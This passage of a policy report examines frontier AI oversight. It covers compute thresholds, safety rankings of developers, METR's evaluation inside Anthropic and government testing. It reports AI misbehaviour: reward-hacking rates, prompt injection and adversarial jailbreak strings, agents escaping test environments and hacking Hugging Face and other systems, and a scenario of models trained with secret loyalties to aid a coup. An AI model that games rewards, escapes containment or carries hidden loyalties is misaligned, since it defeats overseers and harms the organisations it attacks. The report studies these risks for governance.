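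The government has also used its legal powers to single out one company. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock cites the episode as a reason to legislate, because officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process.

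### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided the training compute between large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

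The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306), up from 45 at the end of 2025. Above 10^26 FLOP, the median rises from 7 to 81 over the same period (90% interval: 45 to 148). The number of models added each year also grows in the forecast, so a regulator that hires enough staff for this year's new models would have too few next year.

The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but it seems to assume that too large a share of compute goes to training. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to things other than final training runs. If both patterns held in the same year, final runs took less than a quarter of the total. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that the number of models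 above that threshold may be growing more slowly than forecast. The forecast could also be too low, because the underlying database leaves out less prominent models.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would keep the number of models covered each year steady. Kumar and Manning expect a law covering every new model within a factor of 10 of that run's compute to apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, though the number in a single year could be as low as 6 or as high as 35. If the law covered only models within a factor of about 3, the median would be 6 to 8.

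If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, one company's decision can change every other developer's duties. If Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and a model the size of GPT-5 would be above it. If Anthropic then trained a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov expects, the threshold would triple and the next model of GPT-5's size would fall below it, despite being no safer. Developers would also struggle to know in advance whether a planned run would count, because their competitors rarely publish compute figures. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

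### Regulating the company instead of the model

A regulator that supervised developers as a whole would have a much shorter list than the 165 models forecast, because one developer can release many models. OpenAI alone had 19 notable models in 2025.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for applying frontier rules to companies with certain features, such as very high spending on AI research and development. In their view, much of the risk depends on how a company works, including how it protects its weights and what it lets its models do internally, and these practices affect all of its models, including unreleased ones. They also consider the compute of a single model an unreliable trigger now that developers get so much capability from other sources. A high spending threshold would exempt small companies and academic researchers.

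The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI support the argument, since an overseer who looked at one release at a time would see them too late. The compute estimates also support it, because GPT-5 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP even though OpenAI was one of the two or three best-equipped developers.

Yet spending is also a proxy for capability, and it can fail in the same way as compute. A company that matches the leaders cheaply, through distillation or better algorithms, would fall below the spending threshold. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress stops depending on giant pretraining runs. A regulator that oversaw only a few well-known companies would then miss some of the new ones.

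Spending can be harder to define than FLOP. The same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, so someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as development. A spending test alone would also cover companies that don't develop frontier models. A maker of self-driving cars could easily spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

The FRONTIER Act avoids that last problem by counting a company's revenue and spending only if it passes the compute test. But a very large company with no model above 10^26 FLOP therefore has no duties under the act.

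### Five cases

Grok 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Claude model and a hypothetical start-up's model illustrate the differences. Suppose all of them were released in December 2026, and that Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are correct. Suppose also that the Claude model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Nesov's revised guess for Claude Opus 4, and the start-up's model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years, the start-up has spent $2 billion on AI development and taken in a total of $20 million in revenue.

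| Case | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude model under 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Not this model | Not this model | Not this model | Yes, through Anthropic |
| Grok 4 | Yes | Yes, all duties | Yes, all duties | Yes, probably top tier | Yes, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No | No | No |
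| Start-up with little revenue | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Yes, basic duties | No | Yes, basic duties | No |
| Meta | Yes, if its model is as large as Llama 3.1 | Only with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Only with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Only with a model above 10^26 FLOP; then probably top tier | Yes |

Anthropic probably counts as a frontier developer under the American rules, since its larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the FRONTIER Act requires a company's framework to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic could release a smaller Claude without the transparency report that the bill requires for a larger one, even if the smaller model were more capable.

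Grok 4 is the simplest case, though even its compute figure is speculative. If we treat Epoch AI's margin of error as a 90% range, there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is below 10^26 FLOP. Better evidence on the earlier Grok-3, which was almost as large, makes a figure that low less likely.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is only 3% below the European threshold, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10. On the same assumptions, the chance that the model is above the threshold is about 49%. The Commission would need DeepSeek's records to settle the question. The American thresholds are ten times higher, so the model would probably fall below them.

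The $50 million exemption in the Great American AI Act draft would have freed the start-up, despite its very large model, from every frontier duty until it found enough customers. The FRONTIER Act restores the basic duties, but the start-up still avoids the safety framework and the audit, because those apply only to the large tier, which requires revenue as well as spending.

Meta's position under these laws depends on the training compute of its newest models, which outsiders don't know. Llama 3.1 was below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Meta could cross it whenever it chose to. Running at a third of peak speed, the chips its frontier lab was estimated to have at the end of 2025 could complete that much computation in about three and a half days.

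### How a developer could stay outside

A company could avoid the American thresholds without breaking the rules. If Kaplan is right about research productivity, a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run that exceeds them. It could also train a large model for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The large model would make the company a frontier developer, but the small model's FLOP count would not include the compute used to train the large one.

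A developer can also avoid some oversight by never releasing its models. The FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to others for purposes other than development or evaluation. The start-up in the table could use its model privately for years and have to submit only incident reports to the government. A large developer would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, so this gap is widest for companies with little revenue.

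Corporate structure may offer another loophole. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary its parent company owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the sponsors could fix it with a few words.

Compute counts are also hard for outsiders to check, and their estimates have put Claude Opus 4 on both sides of the American threshold. A regulator that relied on such estimates could pursue the wrong companies. If it used developers' own figures instead, it would need the power to inspect their records.

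A law could close some of the gaps by covering developers that meet any one of its tests instead of all of them. A rule that covered any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP or with $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would include Meta and Anthropic regardless of how they trained their models, and would still include the start-up. To cover the smaller Claude, the rule would also need to apply to all of a company's advanced models. Even then, it would probably not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To cover that model, a regulator would have to test what it can do, and of the rules in force, only the EU's allow a model to be regulated for its capability alone.

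## Do the most capable developers also have the strongest safety practices?

Among the five big American developers, the most capable mostly do have the strongest safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most capable models, and they also take the top two places in three of the main safety rankings. But the best overall grade in the broadest ranking is a C+. SpaceX's AI division also gets much worse marks than Meta, even though their models are about equally capable. The rankings rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a good grade is better evidence of openness than of safety.

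### Four ways to score safety

The broadest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, six of them academics, graded the companies in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Each company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, with a C worth 2.0 and a B worth 3.0.

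Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C) and Meta with 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-. SpaceX's AI division (listed as xAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The panel also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

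In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies based only on their published safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks. Companies score higher for a firm commitment than for a phrase like "we may consider".

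Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do far better by adopting commitments that others have already made. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. But its score is for its May 2025 policy. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that the Future of Life Institute, in its index, criticizes for retreating on pauses. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

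The third ranking measures how well 16 companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored each company using its own public documents up to the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria (83%) and Apple met four (13%). The average was 53%.

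The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 got zero. That doesn't prove their security was weak, because companies have good reason to keep security details secret. But each of the three questions on this subject had at least one company that satisfied it, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about building their models and about the models' abilities, risks and use. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Some of that fall may be because the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

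SpaceX's AI division scored 14, among the lowest in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the division disclosed nothing about its training data, its model's risks or what it does to reduce those risks.

### Capability and safety side by side

The table compares the five developers, using their September 2026 ECI scores to measure capability. OpenAI has since matched Anthropic on that index.

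| Developer | Capability | Future of Life Institute | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st (C+) | 1st (34%) | 2nd (80%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd (C) | 2nd (33%) | 1st (83%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 3rd (C) | 4th (20%) | 3rd (77%) |
| SpaceX's AI division | 4th | 5th (F) | 5th (16%) | Did not sign |
| Meta | 5th | 4th (D+) | 3rd (21%) | 4th (67%) |

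Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first two places in every column. Below them, the capability and safety rankings match less closely, mainly because SpaceX's AI division does worse on safety than on capability.

Five companies are too few for any statistical conclusion. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 match the capability ranking at least as closely as the ranking by framework score does (measured by squared differences in rank), so a match this close would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The order of the top two companies in the capability ranking is also uncertain, as is the order of the bottom two.

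Some companies outside the five did better in safety assessments than some of the five. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 24% for its framework, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, though SaferAI had helped G42 write it. Microsoft kept 73% of its White House commitments, more than Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than SpaceX's AI division from the Future of Life Institute's panel, but the institute thinks those grades largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

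If the link is real, it could have causes other than greater concern for safety. More capable developers have more money for safety staff, and a company has to explain its precautions sooner if its model can break into computer networks. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that promotes safe development, may matter too. Wang and colleagues found that its six members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with such commitments, but its members may also have joined because they already took safety seriously.

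### Published words and actual conduct

A company can do well in these rankings by writing good documents, even if it doesn't follow them. Stelling and colleagues give SpaceX's AI division as an example. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. It also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework before publishing the final version. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A score based only on the final framework does not reflect the broken commitment. The method can also be unfair to a company with strong internal practices, which gets a low score if its framework is thin.

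Companies can earn some points without any effort. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for their White House commitment on watermarking, which helps people recognize AI-generated images and audio, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

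The Future of Life Institute's panel considers some of what companies do, including safety incidents, military work and how their models perform on outside safety benchmarks. But the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered its survey. SpaceX's AI division answered for earlier editions but not this one, which may partly explain its fall from fourth place to seventh. The evidence also predates OpenAI's two-week pause in some training in August, which followed an incident involving Hugging Face.

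Transparency scores also depend on who prepares the evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted reports on their own models for the 2025 transparency index, while the index team wrote the reports for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company that writes its own report can add facts it had never published, which probably helps its score.

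Testing how models behave avoids much of this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 benchmarks that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 51% for Grok 4.7 and 63% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which agrees with the rankings based on documents.

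Google did much better on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in a web page or file that a model is reading. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted best, giving way within 15 attacks in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Google's rank on model behavior would therefore depend on which hazard counted for more and which of its models Gray Swan tested. Such tests also can't show whether a company protects its models' weights or listens to employees who raise concerns.

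### How the choice of weights changes the order

The framework scores show how much can depend on the graders' choice of weights. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to four dimensions:

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |

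Anthropic is ahead because of governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Someone who cared more about the technical substance might give governance 10% and the other three dimensions 30% each:

- Anthropic: 0.3 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.1 × 49 = 31.3%
- OpenAI: 0.3 × (32 + 28 + 38) + 0.1 × 35 = 32.9%

OpenAI now leads, though neither company has changed its framework. A smaller change in the weights would also be enough to put OpenAI ahead, since it takes the lead once governance counts for less than about 19%, with the other three dimensions weighted equally.

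OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on all four dimensions, so it stays ahead of them however the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic's lead in the Future of Life Institute's ranking is also fairly firm, since it comes first in five of the six domains and OpenAI leads only in risk assessment. But each reviewer decided how much the indicators within a domain should count, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the domain scores with different weights.

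A single judgment can also decide the order of companies with close scores. OpenAI met one more White House commitment indicator than Anthropic, while the two people scoring the companies initially disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, or about seven per company, before settling them in discussion with their coauthors. An overseer could reasonably use the rankings to see that SpaceX's AI division publishes much less about safety than Anthropic does, but not to decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI is safer.

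### How much computing power goes to safety

How a company uses its resources is a more direct measure of its priorities than what it promises. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one July week went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%.

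Infobae gives the dates as July 13 to 20. Safety work included alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls the figures conservative.

The amount of money involved is large. Suppose the share of its compute bill that Anthropic spent on training, research and staff use in the first half of 2026 (at least 66%) matches what it counts as research and development, and that the July week was typical. Safety then took about:

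$8.9 billion × 66% × 6% ≈ $350 million in six months

But one week may not be typical, since a large training run would lower the safety share even if the safety teams were doing the same work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A 6% share of compute could therefore go with a much larger share of staff.

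OpenAI's nearest figure, a compute overhead of about 20% for safety monitoring, isn't comparable. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's models for dangerous behavior. Low-compute detectors check a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for a closer look. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is added to the monitored inference and is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If a monitored job needs 100 chips, the monitoring needs about 20 more. The overall overhead depends on how much of OpenAI's work is monitored. The system covers reinforcement learning and some tests for its strongest models, and all inference with its Astra model.

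OpenAI also released internal measurements in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) focuses on how AI agents speed up the work of the company's researchers, including how much code they write and how many experiments they run.

Anthropic says other developers could publish measurements like its own, but acknowledges that there is no standard method. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every computing job's chip-hours, purpose, model and data, then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen mainly want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they consider the basic version too easy to cheat for that. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. The log would also separate monitoring from research, so an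 overseer could compare Anthropic's safety research with OpenAI's without including the compute used to monitor models in use.

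## Does having few leading developers make oversight easier?

Having few leading developers makes oversight cheaper and allows it to be more thorough, but leaves overseers dependent on the companies they check. In the fall of 2026, a small team from METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from public releases. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

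### Why a short list helps

An agency could watch the biggest American training runs by monitoring five companies, whose data centers are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's count of SpaceX's chips showed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because regulators can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because so few companies make the chips. A purchase of 100,000 chips shows up in the records of the chip designer, the packaging plant and the electric utility.

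Tracing the chips identifies their owner, which may be renting them to another developer, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. An overseer would also need the rental contracts.

Oversight is also easier because all five companies are American. Congress could give inspectors the right to enter all of them with a single law, without a treaty, but it hasn't passed such a law.

Having few leading developers also lets evaluators study each one in depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one month-long exercise. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both attempts turned up new vulnerabilities.

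The assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

2.5 people × 11 weeks ≈ 28 person-weeks

Repeating it once a year would take about three full-time staff for all five companies, but about thirty if there were fifty developers. Few people can interpret this kind of data.

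### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is funded by donations. It took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models. Its staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, data on algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic declined a few of their requests for data.

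The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

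The result depends on the analysis method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's early scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

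METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. In informal Slack polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

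Access to more than the public models clearly mattered. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

The team could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup of its research below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low,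 but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, so it is unclear whether METR's finding influenced the decision.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk.

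Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worry METR.

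That is a serious argument, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that trade secrets make full transparency impossible.

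A possible compromise is to show the full report to people with no stake in the race. Zvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Because there are so few leading developers, a handful of legislators and cleared staff could plausibly read every such report.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR was at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and the companies generally choose their own evaluators. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

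Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid offending the developer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents when deciding what to write and redact.

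Despite its dependence, METR has criticized Anthropic. In May 2026 it wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it criticized the report's use of a staff survey (METR, 2026). Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

Outside evaluators' terms of access have also improved. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need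 approval to publish.

The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it. It isn't clear whether the new terms would have let the assessment keep more of its evidence, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors in the largest banks. Bank examiners, though, have a legal right to a bank's records, and even that doesn't guarantee their independence. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

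Expertise is scarce among overseers too. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has also partnered with the UK AI Security Institute and advised the European AI Office. If METR misjudged a risk, several governments might repeat the mistake.

### Government tests before release

The US government's testing center (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute depend mainly on agreements with developers for access to models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

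The US government expanded this work in 2026 but kept it voluntary. By July, it was negotiating standards for releasing advanced models, building on President Trump's June executive order (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). A testing framework followed in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). When the White House announced the framework, officials had not disclosed its text, testing metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders couldn't tell what passing the test would mean.

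A few large developers are easier to bring into a voluntary testing program than hundreds of small ones. But a company can refuse to take part or give testers less time than they need. The tests also come late for any risk that arises before a model is released.

The science of testing models also limits oversight. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure evaluators can learn much from a test beyond its specific settings. A law that forced companies to hand over their models would improve access but would not solve this problem.

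### Companies that help write the rules

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups lobby well. Each member gains enough from a favorable rule to be willing to pay for lobbying, whereas in a large group everyone waits for someone else to pay.

Frontier AI fits this pattern. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems officials work on, and nine mentioned companies managing the information officials receive. These are expert impressions, so they don't show how many rules changed as a result.

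In TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The draft the European Parliament approved the next year didn't treat them that way. But the final AI Act still put special duties on the largest general-purpose models, so OpenAI's influence on the law was limited.

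In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House Accord, which suggests more direct influence, though the accord has no legal force.

Companies don't always want the same rules, which limits regulatory capture. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Legislators can learn from such disputes because each company has a reason to expose weak points in the other's argument. Where the big developers agree, such as on protecting trade secrets from evaluators, legislators have to look elsewhere for the opposing case.

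### Halting a company that the government needs

A government that relies on a developer's models may hesitate to shut them off. On February 27, 2026, in a dispute over limits on military use, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out. The government was willing to act against a leading supplier, but the delay suggests that its products weren't easy to replace. Anthropic's stock market listing in November added another obstacle to a shutdown, which would now hurt public shareholders.

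But the government moved much faster in June, when its export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Forcing a withdrawal is much easier when several developers are close to the frontier than when only one is, because an agency that loses Claude can switch to a similar model from OpenAI or Google.

### Other governments' leverage

Having a single main jurisdiction makes oversight easier mostly for the country that has it. The June order used American law, and foreign users lost access without their own governments having any say.

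The European Union has the strongest powers outside the United States, and it may soon use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. It adds that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing.

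The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies can argue that the Commission has no authority over what happened. The Commission can respond that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and that the agents reached other organizations' computers, but nobody intended those break-ins as tests. If the exemption does apply, European regulators could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one during development.

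The fines may not be much of a threat either. The 3% cap applies to the previous year's turnover, so for a decision in 2026 the most Anthropic could pay depends on its 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion:

3% × $4.5 billion ≈ $135 million

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 30 hours. The limit will be several times higher in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is a stronger threat, but using it would also take away European customers' access.

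### One flaw, many users

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly affect many users at once. If criminals found a phrase that reliably made Claude ignore its instructions, every company using Claude for email or accounting would be exposed.

More developers would help only if their models had different weaknesses. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found strings of text that got around the safeguards of open-weight models, then tried them on closed ones. The strings worked on up to 54% of harmful requests to GPT-4 but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. Differences between companies' models therefore gave some protection, though less than one might hope.

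Central control also speeds up repairs. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw on its own servers and protect every user the same day. With an open-weight model, thousands of users would have to install the fix themselves.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The arguments so far assume that a developer's leaders want to stay within the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens if they don't, or if a head of state wants to use the developer's systems to take power.

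Their argument starts from a practical obstacle that every coup has faced. Its leaders need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do the same jobs would remove the obstacle. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen through any of three routes:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- A developer's executive could train a model with a secret loyalty. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might later adopt one of them without knowing.
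- A small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

Concentration makes the last route easier, because a group needs to control only one or two companies to have the best systems. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a developer can already be months ahead of the public, although a coup would require far more than that.

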